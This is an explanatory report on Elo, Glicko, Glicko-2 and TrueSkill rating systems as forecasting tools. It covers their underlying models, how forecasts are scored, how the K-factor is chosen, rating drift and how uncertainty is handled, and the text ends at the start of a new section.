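# Elo, TrueSkill and other skill ratings as forecasting tools, and their limits when line-ups and opponents rarely change

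## What does a skill rating predict, and how is the prediction judged?

A skill rating is a numerical estimate of the strength of a player or team. Rating systems calculate it from match results, adding points when a competitor does better than expected and subtracting them when a competitor does worse. The difference between two ratings gives a probability that one competitor will beat the other. The best-known system is Elo, which is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Chess players have used it since 1960. Glicko, by the statistician Mark Glickman, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, follow the same principle and also record how uncertain each rating is. Analysts use these systems, or similar ones, for tennis, football, basketball, hockey and professional video games.

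Ratings contain no more information than the results used to calculate them. If two footballers have started every match together, they share the same record of wins and losses, and that record cannot show which of them is better. Similarly, if clubs in two leagues never play each other, ratings can compare clubs within each league, but no result shows how clubs in one league compare with clubs in the other.

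Suppose player A has a rating of 1600 and player B a rating of 1400. Write D for the difference, here 200 points. In its usual modern form, the Elo system computes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which comes to 0.76 for A and leaves 0.24 for B. In chess, where many games end level, the 0.76 is an expected score: the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, stress that the formula does not settle how the score divides. A could win 76% of the games and lose the rest, or win 52%, draw 48% and never lose. Both patterns fit the same rating difference.

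### Two models behind the number

The formula above is one way of writing the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a positive strength and sets the win probability equal to that competitor's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Strength is 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400. A's rating of 1600 gives a strength of 10,000 and B's 1400 gives about 3,162, so A's probability of winning is 10,000/13,162, or 0.76 again. The model is often easier to handle in terms of odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A's odds are 3.16 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two log strengths.

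The Thurstone model arrives at almost the same place by a different story. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, was concerned with how people compare things such as handwriting specimens or lifted weights. Thurstone supposed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, in a bell curve around a typical value. In sport the varying quantity is performance. Each player has good days and bad days, and whoever performs better on the day wins. If both players' performances vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between them varies with standard deviation σ√2, so

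P(A beats B) = Φ(D / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set σ at 200 points, the traditional width of a class of chess players. For A and B the formula gives Φ(0.707), which is 0.76.

The logistic and normal curves agree partly by design. Elo noticed that a 200-point gap under the normal curve gives odds of 3.170 to 1, very near the square root of 10 (3.162). A logistic curve that multiplies the odds by the square root of 10 every 200 points therefore nearly matches the normal curve at that gap. Its odds multiply by 10 every 400 points, which is the source of the 400 in the modern formula. The two curves differ noticeably only when the players are badly mismatched.

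| Rating difference | Bradley–Terry (logistic) | Thurstone (normal, σ = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.638 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| 700 | 0.983 | 0.993 |

When two players' ratings differ by 700 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 57 on the logistic curve and one in 150 on the normal. The difference matters for pricing an upset, but hardly at all for forecasting an ordinary league season. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Elo began with the normal curve, and the logistic was a later approximation that was easier to compute, according to Holý and Černý (2026) in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*.

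### Why only differences matter

Adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. A now has 2600 and B has 2400, but the difference is still 200 and the probability is still 0.76. In the Bradley–Terry form, adding a constant to all ratings multiplies every strength by the same factor, which cancels from the numerator and denominator. Match results therefore cannot be used to determine which set of ratings is right.

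Anyone who fits such a model therefore has to set the level arbitrarily. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes the two usual ways: setting one competitor's value at zero or making all the values sum to zero. Elo placed the strong club player at 2000 because chess players were already used to that figure, and wrote that other numbers would have worked as well. The unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every rating and replacing 400 with 800 in the formula would leave every forecast unchanged.

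A rating measures how well someone plays relative to other rated players, so it can stay almost unchanged when everyone improves. In the 3.9 million classical chess games studied by Ben-Moshe and Genesove, the share of draws rose from about 24% between 2015 and early 2020 to about 28% after the pandemic interruption, while the median rating slipped only from 1951 to 1928. Draws are more common among stronger players. Judged by how often they drew, players rated 2000 after the interruption resembled earlier players rated 2144, and players rated 1700 resembled earlier ones rated 1906. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suspect the cause was the much stronger free chess engines that appeared in late 2020, though they had no data on preparation or on the moves themselves. Lower-rated players gained more, so the improvement was only roughly uniform. But expected scores at a given rating difference hardly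 changed, so ratings would not be expected to move much.

### What the models assume

Both models describe each competitor with one number, so they don't account for how a player does on clay, at home or against an awkward style of play. Adding a term for home advantage, or for having the white pieces, is a standard extension. Thurstone's simplest case also assumes that every competitor's performances vary equally. Elo thought unequal variation mattered little, because if one player's standard deviation is twice the other's, the standard deviation of the difference between their performances is 1.49 times the average of the two, compared with 1.41 times when they are equal.

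In these models, matches are also independent once the strengths are known. If A's chance against B is 0.76, A's chance of winning three in a row is 0.76 cubed, or 0.44, because earlier results don't change A's chance in the next match. The calculation leaves out momentum, fatigue and rivalry.

The third assumption matters most for forecasting because it covers pairs who have never met. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, or equivalently log-odds add. A's odds over B are 3.16, and B's odds over a third player, C, rated 1300, are 1.78. Their product, 5.62, gives A's odds over C, a win probability of 0.85. The formula gives the same probability directly from the 300-point gap between A and C.

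Hamilton and colleagues retell Jech's argument for multiplying odds. Suppose A and C can only be compared through B. A counts as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, C counts as the winner if both results go the other way, and otherwise there is no verdict. The ratio of A's chance of winning to C's is then exactly the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that "a little bold", and their caution seems right, because the argument shows that the rule is natural but cannot show that it holds for real opponents.

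The rule can be tested because it makes the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. A rock-paper-scissors pattern among three players can therefore arise only by luck, not as a lasting tendency. The Thurstone model has a similar rule, but it adds distances on the bell curve, which makes A's chance against C 0.856 instead of 0.849. Real sport breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, and how much that harms the forecasts has to be measured from data.

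### Where the models came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the normal version in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version a year later (some authors date the paper to 1929) because he wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where they had not all met equally often. He tested it on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, apparently unaware of Zermelo's paper, arrived at the same model, which now carries their names. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application.

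In 1959 the president of the United States Chess Federation appointed a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's rating system. Elo found that none of the systems then in use was based on measurement theory, and he built one that was. The US federation has used it since 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970 to rate masters and as a basis for awarding international titles.

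### Ranking, matchmaking and forecasting

A rating system can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Ranking uses only the order of the players, so a system that doubled every gap between them would produce the same list. Matchmaking, the pairing of opponents for an even contest, needs to identify players who are close together, but it can also tolerate gaps of the wrong size. Forecasting needs accurate gaps because the predictions are calculated from them. If A is truly 200 Elo points above B but the system puts the gap at 400, the forecast for A is 0.91 instead of 0.76.

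Fairness also conflicts with forecasting. Holý and Černý want ratings used for pairing players and organising tournaments to be fair above all. They call it "unsportsmanlike" for a model to pull each competitor back towards a fixed long-term level, and they also object to including home advantage. A forecaster would use both if they improved the predictions. This report judges ratings by their forecasts, which Elo also regarded as the proper test of any rating system. He wrote that agreement with chess players' own impressions was no substitute for "success in quantitative prediction".

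### Scoring a forecast

One match provides very little evidence of whether a forecast probability was accurate. Before the 1972 world championship, FIDE's list had Bobby Fischer 125 points above Boris Spassky, which implied 13.4 points for Fischer from the 20 games they played. He scored 12.5. Arpad Elo counted this as a success because chance alone would shift such a total by about two points either way, but with that much variation a fairly poor forecast would have passed too. Judging a rating system takes many matches and a rule for combining the results.

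The simplest rule is accuracy, the share of matches that the favourite won. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how confident the forecast was and depends heavily on who plays whom. Suppose a league is so even that every favourite has a true chance of 0.52. A perfect forecaster will be right about 52% of the time, which looks barely better than guessing. A forecaster who gives the same favourites 0.95 will have the same accuracy, though anyone who bet on those figures would soon lose heavily. In a league full of mismatches, a crude system can reach 80%.

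Log loss takes the forecast's confidence into account. The loss for each match is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result. These losses are averaged over all matches, and a lower average is better. If a forecast gives A a 0.76 chance of winning and A wins, the loss is 0.274. If A loses, the loss is 1.427, because the forecast gave that result a probability of only 0.24. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.693 on every match, so a useful forecaster should average less than that.

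A forecaster minimises expected log loss by stating the true probability. If A really does win 76% of such matches, a forecast of 0.76 averages 0.551. An overly cautious forecast of 0.60 does moderately worse, averaging 0.608. Overconfidence can do much more harm. A forecast of 0.90 averages 0.633, and one of 0.99 averages 1.113, far worse than the 0.693 from a forecast of 0.50, even though A was the right favourite. In the even league above, a forecast of 0.52 averages 0.692 and one of 0.95 averages 1.465.

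Calibration is the narrower requirement that events given a 76% probability happen 76% of the time. It can be checked by counting the favourite's wins across all forecasts near 76%. Out of 1,000 such matches, the favourite should win about 760, give or take 14 or so, and 700 wins would be clear evidence that the system was overconfident. Checking calibration helps to diagnose faults like this, which appear in log loss only as a worse total. But calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Forecasts that gave a randomly chosen player in each match a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

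A common way to score a draw is to treat it as half a win and half a loss, so a draw after a 0.76 forecast has a log loss of 0.851, the average of 0.274 and 1.427. Other methods leave draws out or use a model that forecasts them separately. This choice affects the total log loss, as does the mix of matches. When every contest is nearly even, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores close to 0.693. A system with a log loss of 0.60 in one sport is therefore not necessarily better than a system with 0.65 in another. Log losses can be fairly compared only when both systems forecast the same matches.

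## How does Elo learn from results?

After every match, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected score:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score that the formula gives for the two ratings before the match. K, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. If A is again rated 1600 and B 1400, and K is 20, A's expected score is 0.76. A therefore gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points for a win, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two ratings still add up to 3000.

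If A's true chance of beating B is 0.76, these gains and losses cancel out over many games. If it is only 0.70, A loses 1.2 points per game on average, and the gap narrows until the forecast is right.

### The update as a step downhill on log loss

The rule looks like common sense, but it also follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Write the win probability with e in place of 10:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s)), where s = 400 / ln 10 = 173.7

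The log loss of one match is

L = −S ln p − (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

Since p rises with D at the rate p(1 − p)/s, differentiating L gives

dL/dD = −[S/p − (1 − S)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p)/s = −(S − p)/s

Raising A's rating by a point raises D by a point, and raising B's lowers it by a point, so the slope of the loss is −(S − p)/s for A's rating and +(S − p)/s for B's. Gradient descent, a standard method of reducing a loss, moves each quantity a short way against its slope. If the step is K × s times the slope, A's rating rises by K(S − p) and B's falls by the same amount, which is the Elo update. The update moves both ratings in the direction that would have made the result more probable.

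Holý and Černý prove that the terms in p cancel like this only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Arpad Elo first used, an exact gradient step would be about 27% larger when the ratings are 400 points apart than when they are equal, but Elo's rule ignores this difference. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, considers the difference unimportant in practice because a step based on a single match is a rough approximation anyway.

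Scoring a draw as half a win still gives an exact gradient step, but Szczecinski shows that in the underlying model two equal players draw half their games. Football teams draw much less often, so the model is unsuitable for forecasting separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

### Choosing K: lag against noise

Suppose a player is underrated by a small amount, x points, and plays equally strong opponents whose ratings are correct. On average, the player will score above E by x times the slope of the curve. Between equal players that slope is 1/(4s), or 0.00144 per point, so the player's rating rises by an average of Kx/(4s) per game. With K = 20, each game removes about 2.9% of the remaining error on average, so 0.971^n of the error remains after n games, or about half after 24 games.

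Halving a rating error over 24 games takes about three months for a chess player with 100 games a year, but almost two and a half years for a team with ten matches a year. If that team suddenly becomes 100 points stronger, its rating will still be about 75 points too low after one year and 56 points too low after two. During the first year, its forecasts against equal opponents will rise only from 0.36 to 0.39, when the true probability is 0.50. Removing 90% of the error takes 79 matches, or nearly eight years, and by then most of the players who made the team stronger will probably have left.

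In practice, Elo usually corrects errors more slowly than this, because opponents' ratings also contain errors, lopsided matches provide less information, and the expected-score curve flattens when the error is large. A player who is underrated by 400 points and faces opponents with the same listed rating gains 8.2 points per game on average, compared with 11.5 under the small-error formula.

Raising K shortens the lag, but it also gives more weight to lucky wins and unlucky defeats. Szczecinski uses an approximation in which chance alone gives each settled rating a variance of Ks/2.

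| K | Error removed per game | Games to remove half the error | Standard deviation due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 48 | 29 points |
| 20 | 2.9% | 24 | 42 points |
| 40 | 5.8% | 12 | 59 points |

These values of K span the usual range in chess. In Szczecinski's simulation of 30 players, the variance was 1,762 at an average K of 20, against 1,740 from the formula. The formula was less accurate at K = 60, giving 5,220 against a simulated variance of about 5,800. Because of this variance, a small rating gap is weak evidence of who is better. At K = 20, two players must be about 59 points apart before the higher-rated one has an 84% chance of being the stronger.

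The best K depends on how quickly true strength changes. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, proves an upper limit on the error of Elo ratings when strengths change over time. The limit is the sum of a part due to lag, which shrinks as K grows, and a part due to chance, which grows with K. It is smallest when K is proportional to the square root of the drift, a measure of how much strengths change between matches. This measure allows for the worst case, in which every change widens the existing error.

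Strength may be as likely to rise as to fall, changing between matches by a random amount with a standard deviation of d points. If so, and if the other assumptions of the lag calculation still hold, the variance of the rating's error is about Ks/2 + 2sd²/K, which is smallest at K = 2d. A player whose strength typically changes by 50 points over a year of 100 games has a d of 5, so K should be 10, and the rating will typically be wrong by about 42 points. For a team whose strength changes just as much over ten matches, d is about 16 and K should be about 32, but even with that ideal K its rating will typically be wrong by 74 points.

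Using more information from each match can reduce the lag without adding as much noise. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) adds move quality to the Elo update. A chess engine measures how much each move worsens the player's position, and the method compares this loss with the typical loss at the player's rating. When the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold, the method corrects the rating, and the correction fades over later games unless new evidence renews it. On online chess games, these ratings adapted to changes in skill faster than Elo ratings did. The method needs a reliable measure of quality within the game, which chess engines provide and many sports lack.

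### What the ratings converge to

With a fixed K, ratings never settle on a final value, because every result moves them. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved that if players' true strengths stay constant, the ratings approach a stable pattern of fluctuation that does not depend on the starting ratings. For small K, the average distance between ratings and true strengths is at most proportional to the square root of K, so cutting K to a quarter halves this limit.

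The ratings are also slightly biased. In Cortez and Tossounian's two-player simulations, the stronger player's average rating was too high and the weaker player's too low. A player's average expected score against the field is still correct once the pattern is stable, because the average update must then be zero. But the curve flattens towards its ends, so random errors in a rating gap pull the average expected score towards 0.5, and the average gap has to be wider to compensate. The effect is small at ordinary values of K. At K = 20, the estimated gap between players who are truly 200 points apart would average roughly 204.

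A forecaster works from a single rating list, where the distortion is larger than in an average over many lists. Part of any wide gap on the list is luck, so the favourite's true advantage is usually smaller than the gap suggests. Szczecinski corrects for this by changing the 400 in the formula when making forecasts, while leaving the ratings alone. In his simulations the best value was about 450 at K = 20 and 580 at K = 60. The change made no visible difference to log loss at K = 20, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 at K = 60.

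FIFA's ranking of men's national teams adjusts too slowly to results. FIFA adopted an Elo formula in 2018, with a scale of 600 instead of 400 and a K that depends on the importance of the match. Friendlies have a K of 5 or 10, and at K = 10 a team needs about 72 matches to remove half of an error. Szczecinski found that by July 2024, 80% of teams had not played enough matches to remove 63% of their initial error. The ratings were still spreading out, so the gaps between teams were too small.

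### Fitting the settings to data

Rating bodies mostly choose K and the scale by convention, but both can be estimated from past results. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tried 12 settings on 4.6 million two-player games of Ludo, a dice game. Each setting combined one of four sets of K values with one of three rules for lowering K as a player gained experience. They compared the settings by F1, a measure of how well predicted winners match actual ones. All 12 scored between 0.548 and 0.554, and the researchers picked one of the four best at random.

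The test was not sensitive, so this result is only weak evidence that K hardly matters. F1 depends on which player the model favours and ignores how confident the forecast is, but a badly chosen K does much of its harm by distorting that confidence. The data also came from the game's first months, before skill levels had stabilised. A more useful result is that each rating point was worth about 20% less on the fitted curve than Elo assumes, as though the formula used 500 instead of 400. Szczecinski cites a 2011 analysis by Sonas that found the same ratio.

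When forecasts include draws, fitting the model's parameters to past results can make a large difference. Szczecinski kept FIFA's published ratings, estimated the draw rate, home advantage and scale from matches played between November 2020 and November 2022, and then forecast matches up to July 2024. The model implicit in the Elo rule had a log loss of 0.998, not far below the 1.099 from giving each of the three results a probability of one third. The fitted version had a log loss of 0.891, and simple formulas based on how often each result occurred did nearly as well, at 0.894.

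### Common adjustments

Elo systems usually account for home advantage by adding a fixed number of points to the home side's rating when calculating the expected score E, without changing the rating itself. The football site eloratings.net adds 100. Two equally rated teams then have expected scores of 0.64 at home and 0.36 away, so at K = 20 a home win earns 7.2 points and an away win 12.8. Without the adjustment, a team that has just played several home matches would look stronger than it is.

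Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) divide home advantage into a crowd effect and a travel effect in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*. They could separate the two because many clubs played without spectators during the pandemic while visiting teams still travelled. On average across leagues, the crowd accounted for a little under half of the advantage.

The basic Elo update treats a 5–0 win the same as a 1–0 win. Holý and Černý replace the win-or-lose model with one for goals, in which each team's scoring rate depends on the rating difference. The gradient step has the same form as Elo's, but it is proportional to the actual goal difference minus the expected one. A team expected to win by two goals therefore loses rating points if it wins 1–0.

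A simpler method scores each result by its margin. In Szczecinski's example from the English Premier League, a heavy defeat scores 0, a narrow defeat 0.22, a draw 0.5, a narrow win 0.78 and a heavy win 1. When the steps are unequal, as here, no probability model makes the Elo update an exact gradient step, though the approximation is often good. The final margin also tends to understate the difference in strength. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate that a team leading by one goal scores about 20% less than usual, while its opponent scores about 20% more.

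K can start high and fall with experience, because a newcomer's rating contains a large error and lag matters more than noise at first. The Japan Chess Federation's *Comparison Table of Rating Regulations Revision 1* (2024) sets K at 40 for players with fewer than 30 rated games, and for players under 19 who have never reached 2000. Under the assumptions of the lag calculation, 30 games at K = 40 leave about 17% of a small initial error, compared with 65% at K = 10. The number of games played is only a rough measure of a rating's uncertainty, which Glicko and TrueSkill estimate directly.

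Under regulations approved in December 2023, new players receive a published rating after at least five games against rated opponents (FIDE, 2023). The formula averages the ratings of those opponents and two imaginary opponents rated 1800, and counts the imaginary games as draws. Each half point above an even score adds 20 points, up to a maximum first rating of 2200. For example, a newcomer might score 3.5 out of 5 against opponents who average 1600. The imaginary opponents raise that average to 1657, and the newcomer's total score of 4.5 out of 7 is one point above even, which adds 40 for a rating of 1697. The imaginary draws act as a mild assumption that the newcomer is about 1800 strength, and their influence shrinks as the number of real games grows.

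FIDE counts a rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at about 0.92. Strong players can exploit this by choosing opponents who have much less than an 8% chance against them. Between 2022 and March 2024 a player could benefit from the cap only once per event, but FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced the end of that limit. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points in two months by winning all 11 of his games in weak tournaments, at 0.8 points per win. Since October 2025 FIDE has used the actual gap for players rated 2650 or higher.

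### Why the average rating drifts

When both players have the same K, the winner gains what the loser gives up, so games don't change the total number of points in the pool. The average can still drift as players come and go. For example, a pool might have 100 active players with an average of 1500. If newcomers start at 1500, improve to 1700 by taking points from the others and then retire, each retirement removes 200 more points than the next newcomer brings in. Twenty such retirements lower the average by 40 points, which is called deflation. If weak newcomers instead start at 1500, lose 150 points and quit, those points stay with the remaining players and the average rises, which is called inflation. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) notes that the average drifts whenever the ratings of retiring players differ systematically from the average, or when special rules set the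 ratings of newcomers.

Unequal K-factors also change the total number of rating points. If a newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 10, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, which adds 15 points to the pool. This helps to offset deflation, because improving players gain more points than their opponents lose. Rating floors add points as well. Under the Japanese rules, a player whose calculated rating falls below 1000 stays at 1000. In FIFA's ranking, the winner of a penalty shoot-out scores 0.75 and the loser 0.5, for a total of 1.25 instead of 1. Shelopugin and Sirotkin point out that teams that often reach the knockout stages collect extra points this way.

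A drift that moved every rating equally would not change any forecast, because forecasts depend only on rating differences. In practice, newcomers' ratings are usually the first to be out of line. If the pool's average has fallen to 1450 and newcomers still start at 1500, the forecast for an average newcomer against an average player is 0.57 when it should be 0.50. Corrections by a governing body have a similar effect. In March 2024 FIDE gave every player rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase and raised the rating floor to 1400. This changed the forecast for a game between a player rated 1900 and one rated 2100, although neither had played.

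Promotion and relegation can cause the same problem in football. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated separate rating changes for promoted and relegated clubs in each league in an earlier version of their model. In some leagues the promoted clubs gained more than the relegated clubs lost, and over 25 seasons the surplus left those leagues' clubs overrated in international competitions. The new version uses one value per country, about 38 points on average, which promoted clubs gain and relegated clubs lose.

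Shelopugin and Sirotkin let the total of all ratings grow by a few points each season. Clubs that enter from outside the data start 90 points above the average of the clubs they replace, because clubs tend to be underrated when they leave a league. Taking the same number of points from the remaining clubs to keep the total constant made the forecasts worse for newcomers, relegated clubs and international matches.

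## How do Glicko and TrueSkill handle uncertainty and teams?

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on five games or five hundred. Lowering K as a player gains experience partly solves this, but the number of games doesn't reflect how long ago they were played or how reliable the opponents' ratings were. Glicko and TrueSkill replace the single number with a bell curve over the strengths a player might have. The curve's mean corresponds to the Elo rating, and its standard deviation, sigma, is the rating uncertainty. If the mean is 1500 and sigma is 50, the player's true strength is between about 1400 and 1600 with 95% probability. If sigma is 200, the range is about 1100 to 1900.

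Both systems update the curve using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the previous probability of each possible strength by the chance of the observed result at that strength. A win makes low strengths less plausible, so the curve shifts upwards and usually narrows. The same result shifts a wide curve much further than a narrow one.

### Glicko

Mark Glickman devised Glicko in 1995 for chess. It calls sigma the rating deviation, or RD, and groups games into rating periods, treating all the games in a period as simultaneous. Before each period's games it widens every RD to allow for changes in strength:

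RD = min(√(RD₀² + c²t), 350)

RD₀ is the old value, t is the number of periods since the player last competed, and 350 is the RD of an unrated player. The constant c sets how fast RD grows while a player is idle. If an RD of 50 should take 100 idle periods to return to 350, c is 34.6, and 12 idle periods raise the RD from 50 to 130.

The opponent's uncertainty enters through a discount:

g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3RD²/(π²s²)), where s = 173.7 as before

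The discount is 0.99 for an opponent with an RD of 50 and 0.67 for an unrated one. It comes from averaging the logistic curve over all the strengths the opponent might have, which flattens the curve. For a player rated r, the expected score against opponent j, and the update after all the period's games, are

E_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD_j)(r − r_j)/400))

I = Σ g(RD_j)² E_j(1 − E_j) / s²

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + I)

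new r = r + (new RD²/s) × Σ g(RD_j)(S_j − E_j)

I is the information in the games. A game that one side is almost certain to win adds little to I, because E(1 − E) is close to zero. The last line is the Elo update with K equal to the square of the new RD, divided by s, and each game weighted by g.

If an unrated player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350 beats an established player with the same rating and an RD of 50, the newcomer gains 175 points and their RD falls to 248. The established player loses 4.8 points, less than the 7.0 they would lose to another established player. As with unequal K-factors in Elo, the total number of points in the pool changes.

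Uncertainty also pulls forecasts towards 0.5. Glicko multiplies the rating gap by g(√(RD_A² + RD_B²)), which shrinks the gap more when the players' RDs are larger. A 200-point gap gives the favourite a forecast of 0.75 if both RDs are 50, 0.70 if both are 200, and 0.65 if both are 350. Szczecinski's remedy for exaggerated gaps, a scale larger than 400, stretches the scale equally for every match, whereas Glicko's stretch depends on the two players' RDs.

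A player's RD doesn't shrink to zero, because it grows again every period. With c at 34.6, a player who plays five games per period against equally rated opponents with an RD of 70 ends up with an RD of about 70. At one game per period, it stays near 110. Someone who plays rarely therefore keeps a high effective K indefinitely.

Glicko's formulas rest on approximations that need several results at a time. *A Bayesian Approximation Method for Online Ranking* (Weng and Lin, 2011) reports that Glicko works best with about five to ten games per player in a rating period. When the paper tested it on video game data, updating ratings after every game, Glicko picked the wrong winner 33.88% of the time, slightly more often than the other methods tested. Websites still have a reason to update after each game if their users expect a new rating. According to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post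 by a user of the chess site Lichess, the site applies a later version, Glicko-2, to one game at a time, while the US Chess Federation and FIDE rate games in batches.

Like Elo, Glicko scores a draw as half a win. The International Correspondence Chess Federation uses an extension of Glicko that forecasts wins, draws and losses separately and makes draws more likely between strong players. As a result, a strong player's rating change depends less on the opponent's rating than a weak player's does (ICCF, 2025).

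### Glicko-2 and volatility

Glicko uses the same c for everybody, although a teenager's strength may change much faster than a veteran's. Glicko-2 gives each player their own volatility, which sets how much the RD widens between periods. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) wanted ratings to respond to sudden surges in skill. The uncertainty should rise after a run of results that disagrees with the rating and fall again when results are consistent.

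Write u for the volatility in rating points. The usual starting value, 0.06 on Glicko-2's internal scale, is 10.4 points. The system first works out how far the period's results, taken alone, lie from the current rating:

Δ = (1/(I × s)) × Σ g(RD_j)(S_j − E_j)

If the rating and its uncertainty are right, Δ² should on average equal RD² + 1/I + u². A larger Δ² raises the volatility and a smaller one lowers it. The new u solves

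u²(Δ² − RD² − 1/I − u²) / (2(RD² + 1/I + u²)²) = ln(u²/u₀²) / τ²

where u₀ is the old volatility and τ is a constant, typically between 0.3 and 1.2, that restrains the change. The RD then widens to √(RD² + u²), and the rest of the update follows Glicko.

Consider a player with an RD of 50 who plays ten games against equally rated opponents whose RDs are also 50. A score from 3.5 to 6.5 lowers the volatility, and a score outside that range raises it. The changes are tiny. With τ at 0.5, even winning all ten games raises the volatility u only from 10.42 to 10.46 points. The rating rises by about 61 points, roughly two more than if the RD had not widened. At these settings, a player needs many rating periods in a row with surprising results before the volatility noticeably affects forecasts.

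Another variant, Glicko-boost, reacts immediately to unexpectedly strong results. The procedure in *glicko boost* rates a month of games, increases the RD of any player who scored significantly more than expected, and then rates the same month again.

### TrueSkill, from skill to result

Glicko covers only contests between two players. Microsoft needed individual ratings for online games in which strangers form teams for a single match and several teams can compete at once. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, extends Thurstone's model to these games.

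TrueSkill represents the estimate of player i's skill as a bell curve with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, which measures the uncertainty. In each match, the player's performance varies around their skill with standard deviation β. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances (the additive team model). The match is a draw if the difference between the teams' performances is smaller than a draw margin. Otherwise, the team with the higher performance wins.

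Leave draws aside. The difference between the two teams' performances then has mean m and variance c²:

m = (sum of μ in team 1) − (sum of μ in team 2)

c² = nβ² + (sum of σ² over all n players in the match)

P(team 1 wins) = Φ(m/c)

A newcomer to TrueSkill starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or 8.33. The performance noise β is half of σ, or 4.17. Arpad Elo gave performance a standard deviation of 200 points, so one TrueSkill point is worth about 48 Elo points. A newcomer's σ is therefore about 400 Elo points, close to Glicko's starting deviation of 350.

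After team 1 wins, the difference must have been above zero. Cutting off the negative part of a bell curve raises its average by c × V(m/c), where

V(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. V measures surprise. It is 0.80 when the teams were level, 0.06 when a favourite with m/c = 2 wins, and 2.37 when that favourite loses. Part of the surplus belongs to each player's skill, in proportion to the share of the variance c² that comes from uncertainty about that skill, which is σ_i²/c². The remainder counts as form on the day. Each winner's mean therefore rises, and each loser's falls, by

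(σ_i²/c) × V

while everyone's uncertainty shrinks:

new σ_i² = σ_i² × (1 − (σ_i²/c²) × W), where W = V × (V + m/c)

The exact skill curve after a win is lopsided. TrueSkill replaces it with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, so that the update for the next match can also start from a bell curve.

For a two-against-two match between newcomers, c² is 4 × 17.36 + 4 × 69.44 = 347.2, and c is 18.63. Each winner gains 69.44/18.63 × 0.798 = 2.97 and each loser drops by the same amount. The winners are now on 27.97 each and the losers on 22.03. Every sigma falls from 8.33 to 7.78. In a rematch, the winners' forecast probability of winning would be 0.75.

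| Match between newcomers | Gain per winner | Sigma afterwards | Minimum matches per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 4.21 | 7.19 | 12 |
| 2 against 2 | 2.97 | 7.78 | 23 |
| 4 against 4 | 2.10 | 8.06 | 46 |
| 8 against 8 | 1.49 | 8.20 | 91 |

The last column follows an argument by Microsoft Research. Without draws, a match between two teams gives at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) about all its players combined. Sorting n players by skill takes roughly n × log₂ n bits, so with p players a side, each player needs at least 2p × log₂ n matches. The figures use n = 50. Microsoft found that real players needed two to three times as many matches, because the better side doesn't always win and skills change.

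Matches with more sides are far more informative. An eight-player free-for-all ranks everyone, and the same calculation gives a minimum of three matches. In Microsoft's example with eight newcomers, the winner's rating rises from 25 to 36.8, with a sigma of 5.7. The players in fourth and fifth place have the smallest sigmas, 4.9, because the result limits their skill from above and below. No single formula gives the answer for such matches, so TrueSkill compares each team with the next one in the ranking and repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing.

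A draw is informative for a similar reason. The documentation of a Python package named TrueSkill uses a draw probability of 10%. With that setting, a one-against-one draw between newcomers leaves both means at 25 and lowers both sigmas to 6.46, compared with 7.17 when one of them wins.

### How a skill changes, and how the curve keeps up

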